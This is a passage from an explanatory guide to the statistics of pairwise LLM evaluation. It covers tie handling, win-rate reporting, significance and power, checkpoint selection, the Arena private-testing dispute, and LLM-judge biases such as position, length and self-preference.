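Both models can reproduce the 70–80–50 example exactly, but they give A different leads:

| Method | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry with half credit | 35 |
| Rao-Kupper | 42 |
| Davidson | 58 |

Davidson's method gives the same figure as dropping the ties, because with only two models the ties affect only ν. The figures in the table differ because the methods define strength differently, so an Elo lead from one method is not comparable with a lead from another.

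In both models, ties become more likely as two scores get closer, and a single threshold controls how likely they are for every pair. Ameli and colleagues found this too inflexible for Arena's data, where the errors on ties exceeded 10%, because some pairs tie more often than their scores alone would suggest. Giving each pair its own threshold would solve this, but 150 models form 11,175 pairs, too many thresholds to estimate reliably. They instead gave each model a few tie parameters and calculated a pair's threshold by adding contributions from both models. This cut the error in fitting ties by a factor of about 100. The closer fit still doesn't explain why certain pairs tie so often, since a high threshold could reflect similar answers, similar failings or the kind of prompts the pair received.

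### Equal models or easy prompts

Tang and colleagues doubt that much can be learned about the models from a tie. They tested four rating systems that adjust two models' scores after every vote. A tie normally lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. They predicted each vote from the current scores, then compared the usual procedure with one that left the scores unchanged after ties.

Skipping the score adjustments after ties made the predictions more accurate, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms depending on the system, even though the votes to be predicted still included ties. For example, the accuracy of Elo ratings on votes about search tools rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made practically no difference. This small improvement suggests that the adjustments do slightly more harm than good.

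Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings was almost unrelated to ties, except in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where ties were 4–11% less likely.

That last result is weaker evidence against Rao-Kupper and Davidson than it seems. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts a tie rate of 34% for models 100 Elo points apart and 32% for models 200 points apart. The rate falls steeply only at much larger gaps, reaching 24% at 400 points. A nearly flat relationship is therefore about what Davidson's model predicts for opponents of broadly similar strength.

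The finding about easy prompts bears more directly on alignment claims. When two models both answer a simple factual question correctly, a tie is the right result for that question, but it isn't evidence of how they would handle a harder one. Adding such questions to a benchmark moves the half-credit win rate towards 50% without making the models any more alike.

### GDPval and "wins or ties"

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a result can depend on how ties are counted. It measures professional skill rather than alignment, but the arithmetic is the same. The benchmark includes tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human professional. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

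OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives results under three rules. The last three rows below are calculated from the published wins-or-ties and clear-wins figures.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Half credit | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
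| Ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

The headline figure, which counts wins and ties, was 70.9%, up 32 points from GPT-5. About 18 of those points came from additional ties and 14 from additional clear wins. The table is not enough to tell whether the model's work became harder to distinguish from the professional's or the graders became more willing to call ties.

OpenAI also described GPT-5.2 Thinking as its first model to perform at or above the level of human experts. The 60% score, which counts each tie as half a win, supports this for GDPval's tasks. The 70.9% score, which counts ties as full wins, makes the margin look larger than it is, because with 21% ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would have scored about 61%.

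OpenAI does not define "no ties". The figures do not match what dropping the ties would give, and are much closer to the result of counting each tie as half a win. This is possibly because graders had to pick a winner in every comparison and chose the models in about half of those that would otherwise have been ties.

The term "win rate" also needs checking, because it may include ties even when a paper defines it as wins only. In an appendix that estimates how much time the models could save, Patwardhan and colleagues define it as how often graders rate the model's work better than the human's. They report 39.0% for GPT-5. That figure probably includes ties, since it is close to the 38.8% that OpenAI later published for wins or ties and well above the 35.5% for clear wins.

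Counting wins or ties is reasonable for an employer who wants to know whether a model's work could replace a professional's, since work that is just as good may be enough. Someone who wants to know which of two models is better needs the tie rate too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports only the combined rate of wins or ties, which is 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.5's tie rate were more than 3.8 points higher than GPT-5.4's, giving ties half credit would reverse their order. A difference of that size is plausible, since the tie rates of the two GPT-5.2 models were seven points apart. If OpenAI also published the rate of clear wins, readers could calculate the half-credit win rate, which is the midpoint between clear wins and wins or ties.

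## Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose a judge compares A's and B's responses to 500 prompts and prefers A's on 275, with no ties, giving A a win rate of 55%. Another 500 prompts of the same kind would have produced a different win rate, perhaps one below 50%, so the result favours A only if chance alone would rarely produce it.

### Tests for a single win rate

With no ties to drop, the sign test from the previous section gives:

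z = (275 − 225) / √500 = 2.24

If the models were equal, one or the other would lead by at least this much about 3% of the time. That is below the conventional threshold of 5%, so most researchers would call the result statistically significant.

A confidence interval also shows how large the lead could be:

standard error = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

95% interval = 55 ± 1.96 × 2.2, or 50.6% to 59.4%

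If researchers repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true win rate.

The bootstrap produces a similar interval by resampling. A computer draws 500 verdicts at random from the 500 recorded ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the win rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the win rates form the interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers this unnecessary for simple averages over many questions but useful for more complicated statistics. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is one such statistic because it is calculated from a regression.

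The 95% margin of error for a win rate near 50%, without ties, is about 3.5 points either way on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 4.4 points on Arena-Hard's 500. A win rate of 52% on either benchmark is therefore compatible with no difference. Ties narrow the margin, as the previous section showed.

All these methods treat the prompts as a random sample from a larger population, and they measure only the uncertainty due to which prompts were sampled. If a judge favours long responses, adding prompts will narrow the interval around a biased win rate.

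The ±1.96 rule also assumes the sample is large enough for its average to follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the rule on simulated benchmarks, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

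The rule works worst near 0% and 100%. If the true win rate is 50%, it covers 94.3% with 100 prompts, which is good enough for most purposes. But suppose that A wins 19 of 20 comparisons on a small set of safety prompts. The normal interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%, and if A had won all 20, the interval would have no width at all. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which with z = 1.96 is:

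( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 19 wins out of 20, the 95% Wilson interval is 76% to 99%, and a Bayesian interval that initially treats all win rates as equally likely is almost the same. Both methods need plain wins and losses, so an evaluator has to drop any ties first. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, because that depends on the data.

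### How many prompts a comparison needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If A's true win rate is p, the number of prompts needed for 80% power at the 5% level is roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many prompts.

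| True win rate | Prompts needed | Power with 805 prompts | Power with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 195 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 55% | 780 | 81% | 61% |
| 52% | 4,900 | 20% | 14% |

Both benchmarks can reliably detect a large improvement, but would usually miss a two-point one.

Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. On 805 prompts, only win rates above about 53.5% are significantly better than even. If A's true win rate is 52%, every significant result in its favour will overstate its lead by at least 70%.

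*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one dialogue system to another. A survey of 100 people would detect this preference more than 80% of the time, but a survey of 25 would detect it only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a significant result requires at least 18 votes for one system, or 72%, so any survey of that size that detects the true preference must also exaggerate it.

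Card and colleagues also reviewed 117 comparisons, from a 2019 conference, in which people rated the outputs of language systems on a scale. In 69% of them, the raters saw 100 items or fewer. The most common design, with three raters per item, had too little power to detect small differences. Today's benchmarks are several times larger, but many of the improvements researchers test on them are also small.

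### Two models against the same baseline

Suppose that on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, A beats the baseline 58% of the time and C beats it 54% of the time:

| | C beats the baseline | C loses to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A beats the baseline | 230 | 60 |
| A loses to the baseline | 40 | 170 |

If the two results were independent, the standard error of the four-point difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_C²), or 3.1 points. The difference would then be 1.3 standard errors, well short of statistical significance.

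But both models answered the same prompts, and both tended to win where the baseline's response was poor. Much of that shared luck cancels out if the researcher subtracts C's result from A's on each prompt and works with the differences, d:

standard error = √( Var(d) / n ) = 2.0 points

The difference is now 2.0 standard errors, and its 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. McNemar's test, a sign test on the 100 prompts where the models had different results, agrees:

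z = (60 − 40) / √100 = 2.0

Readers cannot do this calculation from two published win rates, because they also need the correlation, r, between the models' results (0.60 here):

standard error = √( SE_A² + SE_C² − 2r × SE_A × SE_C )

Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation whenever two models answer the same questions.

Ignoring the pairing wastes a lot of data. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons between small open models on tests with right and wrong answers. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

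Kotawala calls a gap "resolved" if the test has enough questions for 80% power to detect a gap of that size. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, including every gap of two points or less. Every gap above five points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved.

This standard is stricter than statistical significance because it in effect requires a z of 2.80 instead of 1.96. A's 55% win rate on 500 prompts has a z of 2.24, so it would be significant but unresolved. As Kotawala acknowledges, the measure adds no information to the p-value of a single comparison. Its practical use is to show how much larger the test should have been.

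### Prompts that come in groups

The calculations so far treat the prompts as independent. But Arena-Hard's prompts come in pairs on the same topic, and a model that wins one may be more likely to win the other. If the two results always matched, the 500 prompts would give only as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error for a win rate near 50% would grow from 4.4 to 6.2 points.

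Miller's clustered standard error handles everything between full independence and a perfect match. With s_i for the result on prompt i and s̄ for the average result:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different prompts in the same group. If results within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On three tests with grouped questions, Miller found clustered standard errors 1.1 to 3 times as large as the ordinary ones. The largest increase was on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

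Even a weak correlation matters when groups are large, because the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a group and ρ is the correlation within it. Kotawala grouped MMLU-Pro's questions by their 14 subjects, which have about 859 questions each. For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the correlation was only 0.036, but it multiplied the variance by more than 30. The number of questions needed to resolve their gap rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the whole test contains. Of the nine gaps, six were unresolved, up from four. Other ways of grouping the questions gave between five and nine, so the exact count is uncertain.

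Repeated judgments on the same prompt also form a group, so they shouldn't be counted as independent results. Arena-Hard has 1,000 judgments, two for each prompt. Treating them all as independent would shrink the margin of error for a win rate near 50% to 3.1 points without adding any new prompts. Averaging the two judgments on each prompt first avoids this mistake.

### Several responses per prompt

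The randomness in a model's responses adds noise that more prompts or more responses can reduce. Miller splits the variance into two parts:

variance of the average = ( variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K ) / n

K is the number of responses per prompt. Collecting more of them reduces only the second part.

If A has the same chance of winning on every prompt, all the variance is within prompts, and sampling four responses to each prompt reduces the uncertainty in the win rate as much as using four times as many prompts. If A always wins on some prompts and always loses on the rest, extra responses to the same prompts don't reduce that uncertainty.

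Miller works through an intermediate case, in which the chances of success are spread evenly across prompts from 0% to 100%. Sampling two responses per prompt cuts the total variance by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. Sampling more can cut it by at most two-thirds. For a benchmark of 805 prompts, four responses per prompt would reduce the margin of error from 3.5 to about 2.4 points.

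Some evaluators instead lower the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At zero, the model gives more or less the same response every time, so the noise within prompts seems to disappear. Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. In one of his examples, that variance triples as the model becomes certain to answer correctly where it had a 60% chance of doing so, and certain to fail where it had a 40% chance.

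### Choosing the best of many

A 5% threshold allows a false alarm in one out of 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. If a paper tests ten useless changes independently, the chance that at least one will differ significantly from the baseline is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. For Kotawala's 40 comparisons, the correction raised the z needed for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 and left 14 gaps unresolved instead of 11.

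Checking the results repeatedly and stopping once they look significant causes the same problem. Kotawala also applied a test that stays valid no matter how often the data are checked, but it required roughly twice as many questions.

Developers can run into this without testing any hypotheses. A training run usually produces many checkpoints (saved versions of the model), and a team may evaluate them all and publish the best. Suppose that every checkpoint is exactly as good as the opponent, and that the team tests each one on its own sample of 805 prompts:

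| Checkpoints tested | Average lead of the best one | Chance that at least one is significantly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 12% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 22% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 40% |
| 50 | 4.0 | 72% |

The best of ten checkpoints will lead by about 2.7 points on average even if none of them has really improved. In practice, all the checkpoints usually answer the same prompts, so their errors are correlated and differ less from one another. With a correlation of 0.5, the average lead drops to about 1.9 points.

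A team can remove this bias by choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its win rate on another. If the checkpoints really differ, the chosen one will probably keep part of its lead on the new prompts. Repeating the training with different seeds addresses a separate source of variation (see the section on whether the training method caused the difference).

### The dispute over private testing

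This kind of selection became the subject of a public argument in April 2025, when Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an analysis of two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased models anonymously on the site and published a score only for the one they released. Meta had tested 27 in the month before it launched Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

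Singh and colleagues argued that publishing only the best of many scores inflates the published score. They estimated the inflation by simulating a family of models with an average score of 1,200, but their figures are inconsistent. The paper's summary reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points for 20.

They also ran two small experiments on the live site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

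The company behind the site, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 Elo points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

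A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate for identical models. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points, so the best of 50 copies would gain about 14 points by chance. With 1,000 votes each, it would gain about 25. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes each, most of that spread would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

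LMArena approves of companies using the site to find their best model. This is a fair defence of the score as a description of the released model, but not as a comparison of training methods. If one company picks the best of 27 models and another submits its only one, the first may lead even if its method produces worse models on average. Singh and colleagues simulated this case.

The 17-point gap between the two copies is consistent with both sides' arguments. It is only about 1.1 standard errors, so it is ordinary noise, as LMArena maintained. But it is also enough to move a model past four competitors, so being able to choose between two noisy scores is valuable.

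#### The gain from Arena data

Companies with more models on the site also receive more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. To see what such data is worth, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts:

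| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues described the change from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. The change is about 204 points on the Elo scale, far more than sampling noise could explain. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly, and they concluded that the gain was specific to Arena.

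LMArena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge, so the experiment isn't reliable evidence about votes on the live site. This objection limits the claim but doesn't refute it, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from Arena's users and prompts also recur on the live site. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Training on past prompts could therefore help with future ones, but the size of the benefit on the live site is unknown. MMLU only tests multiple-choice answers, so it is a weak check on whether the model became better at open-ended conversation in general.

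#### What Arena changed

The two sides also disagreed about who could test models privately. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena said that any developer could do it, and pointed to rules that had been public since March 2024. Those rules, from LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the site, limit the leaderboard to models that third parties can use. LMArena nevertheless promised that a future version would state explicitly that developers may test several variants.

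The argument about open models was partly over definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for these models' share of the data and said the true share was 40.9%. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights but more restrictive terms brings the total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows developers to test several unreleased variants and shares the results only with them. After release, Arena marks the chosen model's score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes". In its reply to the paper, LMArena had promised to require 2,000 fresh votes when more than ten variants were tested in parallel. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit testing to about three variants at a time and to publish every score, but the policy requires neither.

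New votes reduce the bias, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If the score uses only votes cast after the release, the bias disappears at once. If Arena instead adds 3,000 new votes to 3,000 early ones that gave a model an 11-point lead by chance, about half of that lead remains. The policy does not specify which method Arena uses.

### Rankings that depend on a few votes

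The selection of votes can also affect a ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top of a ranking. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and recalculates all the scores.

Removing two of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of GPT-4. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large effect on Bradley-Terry scores because a vote moves the scores in proportion to how unexpected it is. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat lowers its score 19 times as much as a win raises it.

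MT-bench, a set of 80 conversations with expert judges, was much more stable. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that careful prompts and expert judges explain this. However, they also found that rankings are more fragile when scores are close. MT-bench compared only six models, so a clearer gap at the top may be part of the reason.

These are worst cases, and removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. The researchers also found that removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top of a ranking of American basketball teams. The two-vote result mostly shows that the two GPT-4 models were nearly tied, which a confidence interval for their difference should also show. In a head-to-head comparison on 805 prompts, a barely significant lead is more than 50 extra wins, and reversing it would require removing about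 7% of the verdicts.

### How Arena reports uncertainty

Since November 2025, Arena has published two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the model could plausibly hold, given every model's confidence interval. Arena calculates it as follows:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval is above this model's interval

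worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Here is how this works for three invented models:

| Model | Score | Confidence interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,510 | 1,502–1,518 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Y | 1,500 | 1,492–1,508 | 2 | 1–3 |
| Z | 1,490 | 1,482–1,498 | 3 | 2–3 |

Arena considers two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. X and Z are tied under this rule because both could be second, even though X's interval lies entirely above Z's. So a tie on the leaderboard is weaker evidence that two models are equal than the word "tie" suggests.

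Overlapping confidence intervals can also make a real difference look like chance. In the earlier example with a shared baseline, A's interval was 53.7% to 62.3% and C's was 49.6% to 58.4%. These overlap by almost five points, yet the difference was significant in the paired test. For a claim about two particular models, the relevant interval is the one for the difference between them.

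## How the choice of judge changes the win rate

The confidence intervals in the previous section are calculated as if every verdict were correct. But two judges who read the same 500 pairs of responses can give different win rates, and sometimes different winners. Adding more prompts would not resolve this disagreement.

### How a judge's errors change the result

Let θ be A's true win rate, meaning here the share of comparisons in which people would prefer A's response. To keep the formulas short, assume that there are no ties. Suppose that an LLM judge agrees with people on a fraction a of the comparisons where they prefer A, and on a fraction b of those where they prefer B. The win rate that researchers observe is then:

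observed rate = a·θ + (1 − b)(1 − θ)

The first term counts the wins that A deserved and got. The second counts the wins that B deserved but the judge gave to A. An observed win rate of 55% can come about in very different ways:

| | True win rate | a | b | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models, judge leans towards A | 50% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 40% + 15% = 55% |
| A is better, judge has no lean | 60% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 45% + 10% = 55% |

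Both judges agree with people 75% of the time, so their overall accuracy would not tell a researcher which row applies. Rearranging the formula shows what matters:

observed rate − 50% = (a + b − 1)(θ − 50%) + (a − b) / 2

If a and b are equal, the last term disappears. Errors then shrink A's lead but can't reverse it, as long as the judge does better than chance. If a and b differ, the judge also gives one model a fixed bonus. In the first row of the table, the bonus is five points, and A's measured win rate will be above 50% whenever its true win rate is above 40%.

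### Correcting the win rate with human verdicts

Solving the formula for θ gives a correction:

θ = (observed rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

This recovers 50% and 60% for the two rows of the table. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise some false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges and estimates a and b from calibration labels, a small set of trusted human verdicts on pairs that the LLM has also judged.

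The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. If p is the observed rate on n prompts, and the calibration labels include m_A pairs where people preferred A and m_B where they preferred B, then:

standard error = √( p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m_A + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m_B ) / (a + b − 1)

The division at the end magnifies all the uncertainty, and does so most for poor judges. Suppose that A and B are truly equal, that an LLM judges 805 prompts, and that researchers also collect 200 human verdicts, 100 in favour of each model. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for four ways of estimating A's win rate:

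| Estimate | Judge with a = 0.8, b = 0.7 | Judge with a = b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM verdicts, uncorrected | ±3.4, around a wrong value of 55% | ±3.5 |
| LLM verdicts, corrected with the formula | ±13.8 | ±6.8 |
| LLM verdicts plus the average human–LLM difference | ±7.7 | ±5.6 |
| The 200 human verdicts alone | ±6.9 | ±6.9 |

With the less accurate judge, the researchers would do better to use the human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a equals b, the formula beats human verdicts alone only when the LLM agrees with people more than about 85% of the time, even if LLM verdicts are free and unlimited. They estimated a and b for seven LLM judges on Arena comparisons involving an early model, Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which they consider an easier task.

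#### The test on Arena votes

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on six early models, whose win rates in human votes ranged from 21% for LLaMA-13B to 85% for GPT-4. They treated the human votes as the truth and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same pairs. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the pairs for calibration and estimated the win rates on the other 90%.

The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, so even the narrowest could not distinguish a 55% win rate from 50%.

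Correcting the win rates did not always improve the ranking. The share of splits with all six models in the right order rose from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and from 7% to 40% with Claude Haiku 4.5. With GPT-4.1, it fell from 86% to 46%. GPT-4.1's raw verdicts already ranked the models well, so the correction mainly added noise from the small calibration set. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the pairs for calibration, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

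#### Which pairs to use for calibration

The correction works only if a and b are the same on the calibration pairs as on the test pairs. This is hard to satisfy because both numbers depend on the two models as well as the judge. A judge that favors long answers will have a high a when A's answers are longer and a low a when B's are. Calibration labels from an old comparison may therefore give the wrong a and b for a new one. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses.

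The method in the third row of the table has a different weakness. It adds the average difference between human and LLM verdicts on the calibration pairs to the LLM's win rate on the full set. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, and it needs calibration pairs that resemble the test pairs in every relevant way, including how often people prefer A. If people prefer A on 75% of the calibration pairs but only 50% of the test pairs, the judge with a = 0.8 and b = 0.7 underrates A by 7.5 points on the calibration pairs and overrates it by 5 points on the test pairs. The method then raises the estimated win rate from 55% to 62.5%, further from the true 50%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 50%.

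This problem disappears when researchers can draw the calibration pairs at random from the test. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) use this approach to rank many models at once. They combine a few human comparisons with many LLM ones to give each model a range of possible positions in the ranking. With enough human comparisons, there is a probability, chosen by the researcher, that every model's true position in the human ranking falls within its range. The guarantee holds however bad the LLM judge is, because the ranges widen when the judge often disagrees with humans.

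### Position

A judge's values of a and b differ when it favors something that one model does more often than the other. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists such preferences from Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges: longer answers, tidy grammar and formatting, and responses from related models. Google also warns that verdicts can depend on the order of the options.

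Order bias is the easiest of these biases to deal with. Suppose a judge automatically picks the first response in 10% of comparisons and judges the other 90% perfectly. If model A always comes first, it appears to beat an equal model 55% of the time (0.9 × 50% + 10%). If each model comes first half the time, equal models score 50%. A true win rate of 60% then shows up as 59%, because the automatic picks are split evenly and pull the result slightly towards 50%.

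Recent LLM judges still change many verdicts when the responses swap places. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of responses from Arena in both orders, and the judges gave consistent verdicts on 79–89% of the pairs. Some of the changes were probably random, because several judges also gave different verdicts when they repeated a comparison. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same combined verdict every time on the roughly 500 pairs it judged repeatedly. It was still inconsistent between orders on 14% of the full set, so position almost certainly caused those changes.

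When swapping the order of two responses changes a judge's verdicts, the changes need not favour one position overall. If half favour the first response and half the second, they cancel in the average. This may be why Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found position bias of no more than 0.04 in five judge models. The same paper found style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose. Swapping the order does not remove style bias, because a response keeps its formatting in either position.

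### Length

The same is true of length, which caused serious problems for early benchmarks. A developer could raise a model's AlpacaEval score by making it more verbose. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. They used a regression to predict the judge's preference from which models wrote the responses, how much the responses differed in length, and how difficult the instruction was. They then set the length difference to zero to calculate the corrected win rate. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

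The method treats any effect of length as an error, although people may also prefer longer answers, sometimes because they contain more. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, therefore measured LLM judges' preferences relative to people's. In their statistical model, an LLM's score for a response is a rescaled version of the human score plus an adjustment for each feature on which the two may differ:

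LLM score = β × human score + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × bold text + …

A negative γ means that the LLM judge gives a feature less credit than people do. On 5,000 Arena prompts, γ for length was negative for all six judges, from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also gave less credit than people did to creative and engaging answers, and more to bold text. γ for length was also negative on a second dataset, and for GPT-4 Turbo, the judge that AlpacaEval uses.

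An LLM judge can prefer long answers, but less strongly than people do. Removing its preference for length then moves its verdicts further from human ones. Maia Polo and colleagues think their results differ from Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaEval results because they compared individual responses rather than whole systems. Both findings could be right if controlling for length improved the ranking of models in 2024, some of which were unusually wordy, without bringing the judge's verdicts on particular pairs closer to human ones. The newer estimates are also associations in existing data, not results from an experiment that changed only response length.

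Soumik's results make a universal length correction look even less promising. Two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured longer responses, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). All five judges nearly always preferred a complete response to a truncated one, so they were not simply blind to content. The win rate of a model that gives long answers could rise or fall by several points depending on which of these judges a researcher chose.

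### Self-preference

An LLM judge may also favour its own responses or those of related models. In September 2026 Arena published *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which compared twelve LLM judges' verdicts with human votes on 1,460 English conversations from that year. Arena found that the judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did. If that is a relative increase, a model that wins 40% of its comparisons when people vote would win 68% when it is the judge. According to Han and Kim's summary of the study, most of the judges also favoured models from their own family, and all of them agreed with each other much more than with the voters. Even when all twelve picked the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time.

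Choosing a more capable judge may not stop it from favoring its own outputs. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that the more capable ones were often no less prone to self-preference, and sometimes more prone to it.

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this preference is not always a mistake. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified from harmful preference by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, where the right answer is known. It counts the preference as harmful only when the model's own answer is objectively worse. The models that gave better answers were also better judges.

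A judge may pick its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to judge well, whoever wrote the answers, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by adding a baseline for the judge's general quality. Only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

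Han and Kim's data show how easily one can mistake something else for self-preference. For each judge, they calculated how much more it favoured each company's models than human voters did. The last column compares the judge's own company with the average of the other companies, in percentage points:

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models | Own company minus others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
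| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10 | +8 | −2 | +17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7 | +9 | 0 | +13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10 | +13 | +10 | −14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +25 | −11 | −7 | −4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11 | +16 | +13 | +19 |

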